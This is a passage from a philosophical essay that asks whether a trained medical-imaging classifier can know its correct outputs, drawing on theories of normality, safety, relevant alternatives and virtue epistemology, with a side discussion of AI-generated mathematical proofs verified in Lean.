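These figures follow from the simplest version of Goodman and Salow's theory, which excludes a situation only if it is sufficiently less normal than the actual one. A more generous version excludes every situation that is even slightly less normal than the actual one, except those with an error of up to 1 year, which aren't sufficiently less normal than a situation with a perfect estimate.

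| Real bone age | Error | Range known, simplest version | Range known, generous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 to 11.5 | 9 to 11 |
| 13.0 | 3 | 6 to 14 | 7 to 13 |

In the last row, the generous version implies that the system knows the age is at most 13 when it is exactly 13. Timothy Williamson objects to such "cliff-edge" knowledge because he thinks knowledge requires a margin for error. Goodman and Salow leave the matter open.

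Even when the estimate is perfect, the system knows only that the age is between 9 and 11. So it can correctly output "10.0 years" without knowing that the age is 10.0 years. Goodman and Salow also make the idealizing assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know. A system that can only print a single number may have no state that represents "between 6 and 14", in which case the table gives only an upper limit on what it knows. A doctor who understood the system's usual errors could herself form the belief that the age is between 6 and 14.

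### An exact answer in odd surroundings

Sometimes the answer is exactly right but something else is abnormal. Suppose the child's bone age is 10.0 and the system reports 10.0, but the image comes from a kind of scanner that wasn't in its training data. The size of the error can't be the only thing that matters. If it were, the system would know that the age is between 9 and 11, but so would a system whose software had frozen and displayed 10.0 for every child, because its report about this child would also be exact. It would be just as normal for frozen software to display 10.0 for a five-year-old, so by convexity the frozen system wouldn't know that this child isn't five.

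Goodman and Salow compare two ways of treating situations that are abnormal in only some respects. They imagine that Bjorn also takes his temperature, and that the thermometer is badly wrong while the scale is accurate. Surely he can still learn his weight. On the *multi-dimensional* treatment, one situation is at least as normal as another only if it is at least as normal in every respect. The first is sufficiently more normal than the second if it is also sufficiently more normal in at least one respect. A situation with a bad thermometer and a good scale is then neither more nor less normal than one with a good thermometer and a bad scale.

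The simplest version of the theory can't handle such pairs. It lets someone exclude only situations that are sufficiently less normal than the actual one, so Bjorn's bad thermometer would prevent him from excluding any error in the scale. Supporters of the multi-dimensional treatment therefore need the generous version, or a third version that adds a margin for error but doesn't keep every incomparable situation open. On either version, the bone-age system with the new scanner knows that the age is between 9 and 11, provided that the scanner and the error are independent.

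The other treatment derives normality from probability. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, start with a question, such as "How old are the bones?" One situation is at least as normal as another if its answer to the question is at least as probable, given the evidence. (For quantities that vary continuously, they use probability density.) The *typicality* of a situation is the probability, given the evidence, that things are no more normal than they are in it. Situation w is sufficiently more normal than situation v if

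1 − typicality of v ÷ typicality of w ≥ t,

where t is a threshold such as 0.95. For the bone-age system, the typicality of an error is the probability of an error at least that large. Suppose the probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a year, and t is about 0.9545. A perfect estimate again gives knowledge that the age is between 9 and 11. With a margin for error, an actual error of 0.5 gives a range of about 8.8 to 11.2, and an error of 3 gives about 6.8 to 13.2. These ranges are narrower than the simplest version's in the table, because the probability of larger errors falls very quickly on a bell curve.

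On this treatment, what the system knows depends on the question. Suppose the error and the scanner are independent, and each can be ordinary, odd or bizarre, with ordinary ten times as probable as odd and odd ten times as probable as bizarre. If the question is only about the error, a system with an ordinary error can exclude a bizarre one, whatever the scanner is like. If the question is about both, a system with an ordinary error and a bizarre scanner can't exclude a bizarre error with an ordinary scanner, because the two combinations are equally probable. Goodman and Salow think the context of a conversation supplies the question, but they leave open how it does so. A doctor who wants to know a child's bone age is presumably not asking about the scanner.

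The treatments also differ on whether someone can know that every claim in a long list is true. If each of a thousand independent reports has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is about 0.004%. On the multi-dimensional treatment, someone could still know that they are all true, but the probability treatment rules this out because it is so improbable.

### What this implies for the X-ray cases

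In the lung case, both treatments allow the system to know that the patient has pneumonia, as long as shadows are as visible in the new scanner's images as in the old one's. On the multi-dimensional treatment, the scanner is then a separate way in which the situation is abnormal, like Bjorn's thermometer. On the probability treatment, the scanner matters only if it changes how probable pneumonia is, given the image. If the image also shows that the scanner is new, every situation compatible with the evidence has the new scanner, so its unfamiliarity can't make one diagnosis more normal than another.

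The look-alike case is harder for the probability treatment, because the system answers a yes-or-no question. Goodman and Salow note that, relative to such a question, any true answer that is probable enough counts as knowledge, and that this may conflict with Gettier's examples. If the threshold is 0.9, the system's correct pneumonia report counts as knowledge on the training hospital's figures, where 90% of such reports were true, but not on the new hospital's, where 45% were. It seems right to deny that the report is knowledge, but the theory needs some reason to use the new hospital's probabilities.

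Surroundings can also be abnormally good, which doesn't always help. Sam Carter has suggested that abnormal conditions can make knowledge easier to get, but Goodman and Salow disagree. Suppose Bjorn's scale is unexpectedly of laboratory quality, but this time its error is extreme for such a scale, though ordinary for a cheap one. For all he knows, the error is extreme and the scale is an ordinary cheap one, so he can rule out less than if he really had a cheap scale with the same error. Similarly, an exceptionally precise scanner at a new hospital might reduce what the bone-age system knows if the system's estimate were unusually far off for that scanner. This surprising result follows from counting the system's usual equipment as part of what is normal.

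### True in a normal way

Other philosophers use normality to decide which beliefs count as knowledge, without measuring how much someone knows. In 2013 Brian Ball proposed that knowledge is normal belief. Peet and Pitcovski report in *Normal Knowledge* that he developed the idea within proper functionalism, but they argue instead that knowledge is *characteristically safe true belief*. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false.

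A property can be characteristic in this sense without being frequent. Living to an old age is characteristic of turtles, even though most die very young. A normal thing must also have its characteristic properties in the normal way. Ravens inherit their blackness, so an albino raven painted black isn't a normal raven. Similarly, a belief can be safe and true without being knowledge. In an example by Duncan Pritchard, a man reads a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random, while someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match every reading. The man's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he doesn't know what the temperature is.

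Peet and Pitcovski contrast this with the case of a patient, Mark, whose doctor tells him he has a brain tumor, based on a test that doesn't work on brains like his. He does have a tumor, and the doctor later confirms it with a reliable test. She would have told him if that test had shown otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski think Mark now knows he has a tumor, even though he has heard nothing new, because ordinary medical practice protects him from error. If they are right, a radiologist who checks the X-ray system's reports could turn another doctor's true belief into knowledge. The knowledge would be the doctor's, and the check wouldn't improve the way the network produced its report.

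The scanner-mark case seems similar to the painted raven case, since the report is true but not in the way that pneumonia diagnoses are normally true. But whether it is abnormal depends, as it did for Plantinga and Graham, on whether the standard comes from the designers' intentions or from the network's training. Peet and Pitcovski allow that design can set the standard for an artifact such as an alarm clock, but they leave open which explanations of safe true beliefs are normal.

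Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, uses a similar idea of normality in a theory of justification. He imagines a computer that picks its background color at random, with a one in a million chance of red and otherwise blue. He turns it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith's belief that the screen is blue would be more likely to be true than Bruce's, since eyesight is wrong more often than once in a million. Yet only Bruce seems justified in believing it. If Bruce were wrong, there would have to be an explanation, such as strange lighting, whereas a red screen would need no more explanation than a blue one.

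Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to a proposition if the most normal situations in which both are true are more normal than any in which the evidence holds but the proposition is false. Whether a network's reports have this support depends on how false reports come about. If one in ten patients with exactly this kind of image is healthy, and nothing distinguishes them, a false report needs no special explanation and is more like the red screen. If false reports occur only when something interferes, such as a patient moving during the scan, a false report is more like a mistake in Bruce's eyesight. Two equally accurate systems could therefore differ in the normic support they give.

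In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant object to Smith's account with the example of an eye exam. You read a long series of clear letters, and the doctor then tells you that you made exactly one mistake. You still seem justified in your belief about each letter, and also in believing the doctor. But these beliefs can't all be true, so they can't all have normic support. Smith could say that some of them are unjustified because of differences you can't detect, or that you are no longer justified in any of your beliefs about the letters. Littlejohn and Dutant find both answers unacceptable. Similarly, if an auditor told a doctor that exactly one of yesterday's hundred X-ray reports was wrong, it would be odd if she then had to stop believing all of them.

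Littlejohn and Dutant conclude that normality belongs in the theory of knowledge. They suggest that someone knows something if she believes it on a basis that would give her only true beliefs in every case at least as normal as her own. The reference to a basis helps with the scanner-mark case, where the image may contain good evidence of pneumonia in the lung but the network relies on the mark. Goodman and Salow's theory doesn't cover people who believe something only for bad reasons, so it needs a similar addition.

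### What could order situations for a trained system

All of these theories need an ordering of situations from more to less normal, and for a trained system the obvious source is the training data. Situations that were common in training would be normal, and rare ones abnormal. This may work for the bone-age system on familiar images. If engineers test it on similar children and find that small errors are common and large ones rare, those frequencies give the ordering assumed above.

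In the scanner-mark case, though, frequencies give the wrong result. Most of the marked images in training came from patients with pneumonia, so a marked image from a healthy patient would be abnormal. If such images were rare enough, the network could exclude that possibility, and its true report at the new hospital would be knowledge. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses a similar example, in which image classifiers distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. The paper considers whether this is a failure of the learning algorithms or the best inference that the training data support. If it is the best inference, the data alone can't show that a land bird in front of a lake is normal.

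Frequencies also can't rank situations that never occurred. If no training image came from the new scanner, large and small errors on its images both have a training frequency of zero. Assuming that errors there will resemble errors on the old scanner would take for granted what we are trying to find out. The training process doesn't settle this either. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that learning algorithms typically minimize error on the training distribution without accounting for uncertainty outside it.

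Engineers can also train a program to measure how normal an input is. *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) describes a program trained only on healthy engines. It accepted new healthy engines as normal, and its abnormality score rose as engines deteriorated. So a program can learn an ordering of inputs that extends beyond its training cases, but Goodman and Salow compare situations that share the same evidence. If the X-ray system's evidence is the image, a sick patient and a healthy one with identical images would get the same score. Staff could use the score to identify an unusual image, but not to determine which diagnosis would be abnormal.

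Smith's idea that abnormal situations need more explanation seems more promising. If a patient has a shadow typical of pneumonia but no pneumonia, something else must explain the shadow. If a healthy patient's image has the scanner's mark, the use of that scanner is enough to explain it. An error would therefore be abnormal in the lung case but not in the scanner-mark case. In the look-alike case, an error would be explained by the fact that many patients have the other disease, which is already true in the actual situation. The error would arguably be no less normal than a correct report, so the system's correct report wouldn't be knowledge.

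This ordering depends on which feature the network uses, which may not be clear from its record on familiar images. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that correct outputs on shifted inputs are better evidence that a model has captured the real pattern, because a model that relied on one hospital's way of preparing its images would do just as well on more images from that hospital. Success with the new scanner in the lung case is evidence of this kind, but success in the scanner-mark case isn't, because the mark is still correlated with pneumonia.

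## Whether the correct output could easily have been wrong

Henderson and Horgan used a region full of barn facades to ask whether Athena is justified in her beliefs, but the example was first used in an argument about knowledge. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they pass. Henry has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and he correctly says that one of them is a barn. Most of us would say he knows it is a barn.

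Now suppose the district is full of papier-mâché facades like the ones around Athena. Henry has just arrived and hasn't passed one yet, but if a facade had stood where this barn stands, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman thinks when we learn this, we are strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows. Yet Henry's evidence is the same as before, and a real barn still causes his visual experience. Neither the traditional definition of knowledge nor the causal theory Goldman proposed in 1967 can explain the change.

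His explanation is that knowing something means being able to tell its truth apart from the relevant alternatives. English speakers once commonly used "know" this way, as when Hamlet says he knows a hawk from a handsaw. Nobody has to rule out every logical possibility, or we would know almost nothing about the world. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a fake, but the facades make that possibility relevant.

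A person can have knowledge even when a relevant mistake is possible. In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves visit the same field, and Oscar would take a wolf for a dog. But surely he knows that the dachshund is a dog, because he bases his belief on its long body and droopy ears, which a wolf doesn't have. Goldman therefore counts only *perceptual equivalents* against him, meaning alternatives that would lead him to the same belief through an experience that is the same in every respect that matters to the belief.

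This restriction is useful for the X-ray system, if the system has anything like beliefs. In the look-alike case, the other disease triggers the report through the same kind of shadow, so it is an equivalent of pneumonia for this system. If the system also mistook some implant for pneumonia because of the implant's bright edge, that mistake wouldn't count against a report caused by a shadow. In the scanner-mark case, only the mark affects the report, so a healthy patient's image with the mark is an equivalent of a sick patient's, however different their lungs look.

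### Safety and sensitivity

Around the year 2000, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard defended a similar condition, *safety*, which is about the risk of error and not about danger. A belief that p, formed by method m in situation w, is safe if and only if p is true in every situation w′ such that

d(w, w′) < ε, and m produces the belief that p in w′.

Here d measures how different two situations are, and ε sets how different they can be and still count as similar. A weaker version requires p to be true in *nearly* every such situation. Robert Nozick's older *sensitivity* condition instead requires that the person wouldn't believe p if p were false. For example, a visitor to an ordinary zoo may believe that a zebra she sees isn't a disguised mule. Her belief is safe because nobody there disguises mules, but it isn't sensitive, because a disguised mule would fool her.

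Vandenburgh applies safety to users who believe a model's outputs. The relevant situations are then similar ones in which the model gives the same output, so most of his argument also applies to the model's own state, if that state is a belief.

He compares some reliable models to a well-known legal example. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Someone who blames Blue Bus will probably be right, but another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the evidence would have been the same. Similarly, whenever a model that picks the most likely answer from background statistics is right, it could easily have been wrong on the same evidence.

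Vandenburgh adds that we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring and act. A court that has only the bus statistics should keep looking for witnesses and shouldn't punish the company. This seems too strong as a rule for action in medicine, since doctors often treat a probable infection before they know what it is. It is more plausible as a rule about when to stop investigating. A doctor who merely thinks pneumonia is likely has a reason to order another test, even after she starts treatment.

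### Similar images and similar situations

Engineers can easily calculate the distance between two images, for example by averaging the differences between their pixels, but Vandenburgh gives two examples to show that this distance can't serve as d. If a patient had stood a few centimeters to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel might have changed. If someone hacked a hospital's records and made a healthy patient's X-ray identical to a sick patient's, the distance between the images would be zero, although a great deal about the world would have to be different for this to happen.

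A better measure of distance between images can deal with the first example. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge possession and knowledge transmission*, discusses FaceNet, a Google system trained to recognize faces on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It turns each photograph into 128 numbers that give its position in a "face space", and training moves photographs of the same person closer together. Two pictures of one person from different angles can therefore be close in this space even if their pixels have little in common. Nagel argues that FaceNet's identification is safe when a new photograph lies closer to others of that person than to any photograph of anyone else, because a slightly different photograph would still have led to the right name.

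She limits this claim to people with distinctive enough faces and notes that indistinguishable twins effectively share one position. The hacked records are a harder problem, because identical images always have the same position. As with Buijsman's measure of similarity, the images alone don't show how easily the system could have been wrong.

### The look-alike case in numbers

Suppose that pneumonia affects 10% of the patients at both hospitals. The look-alike disease affects 0.2% at the old hospital and 15% at the new one. The system reports pneumonia for 95% of patients who have it, 90% of those with the look-alike disease and 0.5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, this gives:

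| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 1,000, of whom 950 reported | 1,000, of whom 950 reported |
| Patients with the look-alike disease | 20, of whom 18 reported | 1,500, of whom 1,350 reported |
| Everyone else | 8,980, of whom 45 reported | 7,500, of whom 38 reported |
| All reports of pneumonia | 1,013 | 2,338 |
| Share of those reports that are true | 94% | 41% |

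The same result follows from Bayes' theorem. For the new hospital,

P(pneumonia | report) = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.005) ≈ 0.41.

The hospitals differ in which patients might have been scanned. Vandenburgh suggests treating the actual patient as a random draw from the local population. A possibility is then nearby if its probability, given the system's output, exceeds some threshold. At the old hospital, 1.8% of patients with a positive report have the look-alike disease. At the new one, 58% do, so this error is a nearby possibility on any sensible threshold. A correct report there is therefore unsafe even when the patient has a typical case of pneumonia, just as Henry's belief is unsafe even though he is looking at a real barn.

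The look-alike disease could be much less common than this and still make the error a nearby possibility. If the threshold is 10%, the disease would have to affect only about 1.2% of patients. An outbreak could make it that common within weeks, and a hospital that checked only whether the software was working would find nothing wrong.

The system's reports of no pneumonia are much less affected. They are correct 99.4% of the time at the old hospital and 99.3% at the new one. By the standard of safety, correct negative reports at the new hospital might therefore count as knowledge even though correct positive ones might not. A positive report there is still good evidence for a weaker conclusion. About 98% of the patients who get one have either pneumonia or the look-alike disease, so a doctor who knew about both diseases could learn from the report that her patient had one or the other.

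These figures also show a weakness in the probability reading. With a threshold of 10%, a positive report at the old hospital is safe, because only 6% of such reports are false. But if Blue Bus ran 94% of the buses, the same threshold would make it safe to believe, on that evidence alone, that Blue Bus caused the crash, and Vandenburgh would not call that belief knowledge. A probability threshold can't separate the two cases, so he also needs his other requirement, that the answer come about for the right reason. Martin Smith suggests that an abnormal error is one that needs a special explanation. This might separate the cases, but only if the old hospital's false reports need such an explanation.

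### Irrelevant features

Vandenburgh hopes to explain right reasons in terms of safety too. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull in a photograph with water in the background. To find out whether it relied on the water, we can keep the background and replace the gull with a warbler. If the model would still have reported a gull, he says, there is a similar situation in which it is wrong, and its correct answer was unsafe. The system in the scanner-mark case clearly fails the same test, because it still reports pneumonia when we replace the sick lung with a healthy one and keep the mark.

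This test can disagree with the probability threshold. Suppose that staff at the new hospital almost never use the marked scanner for patients without pneumonia. A marked image from a healthy patient is then very improbable, so the report counts as safe on the probability reading, though it fails the replacement test. Vandenburgh acknowledges a related difficulty. Animals and their backgrounds aren't independent, so it is hard to say how the images would have varied.

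One way to settle the matter is to ask how easily the habit itself could have been different. If it depends on one manager's preference, the system could easily have been wrong, even though errors have so far been rare. If the marked scanner is in a ward that admits only patients with confirmed pneumonia, the report seems safe on either approach to what could easily have happened. Only someone who insists on considering a healthy lung in that scanner, whatever the hospital's rules, would still call the report unsafe. But most people would hesitate to say that a system that never examines the lung knows that a patient has pneumonia. So safety may not be enough for knowledge, even if knowledge requires it.

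Relying on an irrelevant feature doesn't always make an answer unsafe, either. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives a second number y, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. When x is 1, z is 1 if y is 0, and 1.3 if y is 1. The answer is therefore always right. A method that looked for the inputs behind the answer could reasonably pick out y, because y does change z. Yet no change to y could ever have made the model wrong.

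The size of the influence matters. If the formula were x − 0.6xy, then z would be 0.4 when both numbers were 1, and the model would wrongly output "0". An X-ray network would be like the original model if a scanner's mark made it somewhat more confident but it never reported pneumonia without a shadow in the lung. Evidence that a network responds to the mark is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle whether the network's correct reports are safe.

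### Deliberate attacks

Vandenburgh argues that a classifier can know things even though tiny deliberate changes to an image can make it wrong, by comparing it to people. A skilled liar can deceive almost anyone, and a zoo could pass off mules as zebras. We still learn things from other people and from visits to the zoo, because these tricks are remote possibilities in ordinary life.

On his view, the safety of a system's outputs depends on whether someone is likely to attack the system where it is used. A hospital can therefore protect the safety of its system's reports by controlling who has access to the images, without changing the network. That won't work for a system that examines posts on social media, where anyone can upload an altered picture and many people have a motive to. If attacks become common enough, they also undermine correct answers about unaltered pictures, just as facades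 undermine Henry's belief about a real barn. Vandenburgh makes the same point about generated images and news stories. Once enough of the images and stories on a platform are fake, a reader can't know that a genuine one is genuine without further evidence.

This seems right about knowledge, but it makes an output's safety depend on the intentions of strangers. If an insurer started to pay a clinic more for each patient with pneumonia, someone there would have a reason to tamper with the images. Reports that had been safe might stop being safe, and neither the system nor the doctor would have any sign of it.

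### Does Henry know?

All this assumes that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, but William Lycan, among others, thinks he does. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge may not have consistently implied that Henry lacks knowledge until certain philosophical traditions shaped it.

*Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. They were given a version of the story in which a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings in a farming area, and the townspeople have put up facades that look like houses. Gerald drives through and correctly points out a cow and a real house. Some participants rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("doesn't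 know") to 6 ("knows"). The researchers kept the answers of the 169 people who understood that Gerald saw what he thought he saw.

| Average rating | Gerald has passed no facades | Gerald has passed many facades |
|---|---|---|
| Knows he saw a cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Knows he saw a house | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People were a little less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but on average they still said he did. The number of facades he had already passed made no significant difference, but participants' age did. Those over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64, close to the middle of the scale, while younger participants gave it 4.89, almost the same as they gave the cow. Answers about the house also varied more than those about the cow, so the averages may hide a real disagreement. Later research found that even professional epistemologists tend to ascribe knowledge in such cases.

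A defender of safety can reply that such judgments are poor evidence about unusual cases. Nagel argues that we learn to recognize knowledge much as we learn to recognize faces, by meeting many examples and correcting our mistakes. Drawing on neuroscience, she describes this kind of learning as very accurate where we have seen many examples but often poor at going beyond them. She doesn't discuss barn facades, but if she is right, our judgments about them may deserve less trust than our judgments about everyday ignorance, because few of us have dealt with someone surrounded by perfect fakes. People's verdicts on Henry would then have the same problem as the X-ray system's reports, since both are produced under unfamiliar conditions.

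This reply weakens Goldman's own verdict as much as it weakens the survey. In another lecture from the same series, *The strange divergence between intuitive and reflective knowledge attribution*, Nagel cites an experiment in which readers of a story that merely mentioned that clocks sometimes stop no longer thought that a person who glanced at a *working* clock knew the time. Talk of facades may have a similar effect, so that we deny that Henry knows because we are thinking about mistakes, rather than because he could easily have made one.

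García Rodríguez (2018) takes an intermediate position in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*. He argues that the story is ambiguous about which visual ability the driver has, and that in a clearer version the driver has limited knowledge that there is a barn ahead.

The argument for denying knowledge seems stronger in the look-alike case than in Henry's. Someone who thinks Henry knows, and who treats the two cases alike, has to say that the system knows a patient has pneumonia whenever its report happens to be true, even at a hospital where 59% of such reports are false. That view is possible, but a doctor there couldn't tell which reports counted as knowledge. Even if we called all the true reports knowledge, she would still need to find out whether the report in front of her could easily have been wrong.

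### How similar is similar enough?

The definition of safety is incomplete until someone specifies which situations count as similar. Goldman saw the same problem in deciding which possibilities are relevant. He asked whether the possibility that Henry is looking at a facade is relevant if the only facades are in Sweden, or if Sweden once had a single facade that no longer exists. One view is that the meaning of "know" determines a correct answer for every situation. Another is that the answer also depends on what the speaker has in mind. For example, someone who has just come from a class on Descartes's evil demon may take seriously possibilities that she would normally ignore. Goldman found the second view attractive but left the question open.

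Vandenburgh's threshold requires several choices, although it looks more precise. At the old hospital, 1.8% of positive reports are about patients with the look-alike disease and 4.4% are about other patients without pneumonia. If the threshold is 5% and we count these as two possibilities, neither is nearby, so a correct report is safe. If we count them as one possibility, "the patient doesn't have pneumonia", its probability is 6.2% and the same report is unsafe. We also have to choose which patients to include. If the new hospital sends everyone with the look-alike disease to a separate building with its own scanner, a report from the main building may be safe even if the figures for the whole hospital would make it unsafe. Buijsman's range of evaluation raised much the same difficulty for reliability.

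We can reasonably settle the second choice by asking who might easily have been in front of that scanner on that day, which depends on how the hospital works and not on how we group its patients. The threshold and the division into possibilities seem harder to justify. But "know" is a vague word, and a theory of it needn't be more exact than the word is. These details don't affect the main example. If 58% of positive reports are about people with a different disease, a correct report could easily have been false by any standard we would want to use.

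### Truths that could not have been false

Mathematics raises another objection, because 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible situation. If a student believes that 7 × 8 is 56 only because she picked 56 at random from a list of numbers, her belief couldn't have been false. It is therefore safe by the definition above, even though it isn't knowledge.

The usual reply is that safety has to apply to how a belief is formed, not just to the belief itself. Williamson's version, which Nagel quotes, does this by requiring that if someone knows p on a certain basis, then in every close case, any similar proposition she believes on a similar basis is also true. The student fails this condition because, by the same method, she could easily have come to believe that 7 × 8 is 54.

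Recent work by AI systems gives the reply some practical importance. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the *local smoothing conjecture*, which implies that waves can focus extremely sharply only for short periods. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the company's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation. The next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step mechanically.

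The conjecture is true in every possible situation, so a model that had guessed "true" couldn't have been wrong about it. To decide whether a model *knows* that it is true, we have to ask how easily the same method could have led to a false conclusion about a similar problem. Open problems are unfamiliar conditions because no correct solution can have been in the training data. The method can also encourage errors. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that for an earlier set of results OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

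OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts in that earlier set, all three from a group that had no Lean proofs. This low rate isn't the model's error rate, because it leaves out failed attempts that OpenAI never released and any mistakes that nobody has found yet.

Checking proofs in Lean changes the method, because people then accept a result only if its proof passes the check. The model may produce more bad arguments on unfamiliar problems, but Lean applies the same rules to them as to familiar ones and rejects the bad arguments. A formal theorem that passes therefore satisfies Williamson's condition far better than an unchecked argument by the same model. The knowledge may belong to the model and the software together, or to the people who rely on both. If the model can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one without Lean, its belief before the check was no safer than its unchecked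 work in general.

However, only the theorem as stated in Lean's language passes this test. *FaithSieve* (2026), a study of how to evaluate written proofs, points out that a successful check is enough only if the formal statement matches the original claim. If someone translates a conjecture wrongly, Lean may correctly certify a different theorem. So anyone who wants to know that the conjecture is true still has to compare the two statements, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

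Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors. The Lean proof verified the statement, but someone who took it as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

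Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The paper's bound on the result of one operation requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, so it proves less than the paper states. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader can therefore know from the Lean check that the main theorem is true without yet knowing whether each lemma in the paper is true as written.

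Checking a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result gave him no understanding of that result. This is a loss for a mathematician, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

Doctors can't check an X-ray report the way Lean checks a proof. A laboratory test can catch some of the system's mistakes, and if staff always ran one before accepting a diagnosis, the combined method would be safer than the network alone. But the test can also be wrong, and whether it can distinguish pneumonia from the look-alike disease also depends on which diseases its makers considered.

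## Whether the success comes from the system's competence

A network that relies on a scanner's mark doesn't seem to know that a patient has pneumonia, even where its reports are safe. Virtue epistemologists explain this by holding that someone knows something only if she gets it right because of her own ability, and an ability to find marks isn't an ability to recognize pneumonia.

Ernest Sosa, who started virtue epistemology in the early 1980s, treats forming a belief as a kind of performance, like shooting an arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* sets out his terms. A performance is *accurate* if it achieves its aim, *adroit* if it manifests competence, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A competence is a disposition, based in the performer, that would make success at least highly likely in suitably normal conditions. The aim of a belief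 is truth, so a belief is apt if it is true because the believer is competent. Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*, the basic grade of knowledge.

Beddor and Pavese's *Modal Virtue Epistemology* illustrates the terms with three skilled archers. Wendy's shot is adroit but not accurate, because a gust of wind blows her arrow off course. A gust also diverts Don's arrow, but a second gust blows it back into the bullseye, so his shot is adroit and accurate but not apt. Norm hits the bullseye in still air, and his shot is apt. Don resembles Gettier's Smith, who reasoned well but whose conclusion was true by luck rather than because of his reasoning.

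A performance doesn't have to be intentional, since Sosa applies the same terms to a heartbeat. So the theory can cover a network that intends nothing, if it has something like beliefs. In later work Sosa separates *functional* beliefs, which guide behavior without anyone consciously asking a question, from *judgments*, in which a thinker deliberately tries to answer a question competently. The X-ray system could have functional beliefs but not judgments.

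### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts: the *seat* is the standing skill, the *shape* is the performer's present state, and the *situation* is the surroundings. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, applies this to a good driver. When she is sleepy or slightly drunk, she keeps her skill but isn't in the right shape to drive. In a hurricane, she may be in perfect shape but in an unsuitable situation. In either case she lacks the complete competence, so if she gets home anyway, her success isn't apt.

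For the X-ray system, the skill is in the weights. Its shape is bad if, for example, a faulty setting turns every image upside down before the network receives it. Its situation includes the scanner and the patients. The question "Is this system competent at the new hospital?" can therefore have two correct answers, depending on whether the person asking means the skill alone or the complete competence.

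Almost any disposition would succeed in some conditions, so Sosa needs a way to choose which conditions count. According to *Sosa’s Epistemology in Perspective*, he argued in 2010 that this depends partly on when a society values good performance. We assess people's eyesight when they are sober, alert and in good light because that is when it matters to us. Graham instead looks to the history that gave a process its function. If hospitals need a trained network to read blurred images, Sosa can count those conditions as suitable even if training included no such images. A network that fails on them then lacks a competence the hospital needs and isn't merely outside its normal conditions.

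Training can sometimes supply the missing competence. In *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, Azzouni (2024) discusses research on image networks that learned from clear pictures and failed badly on blurred ones. Networks trained on pictures blurred the way human peripheral vision is recognized objects better. This broader training gave them a skill that works in more situations.

### Success that could easily have been failure

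On Sosa's account, a shot can be apt even if the archer could easily have missed. Perhaps a rival nearly drugged her or a strong gust nearly crossed the range, but she still hit the bullseye because she shot well. Beddor and Pavese mention a closer parallel to barn country. An archer picks one of a hundred targets at random and hits it, unaware that force fields protect the other 99. The shot still seems skillful.

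This is how Sosa can grant animal knowledge to Henry, who sees the only real barn among facades. In 2007 he stopped treating safety as a condition on knowledge, partly because we could easily have been dreaming at many waking moments. If that possibility made our waking beliefs unsafe, a safety condition would mean we learn very little by looking. He kept a weaker requirement, that the belief be true in similar cases where the person uses the same skill *in similar shape and a similar situation*.

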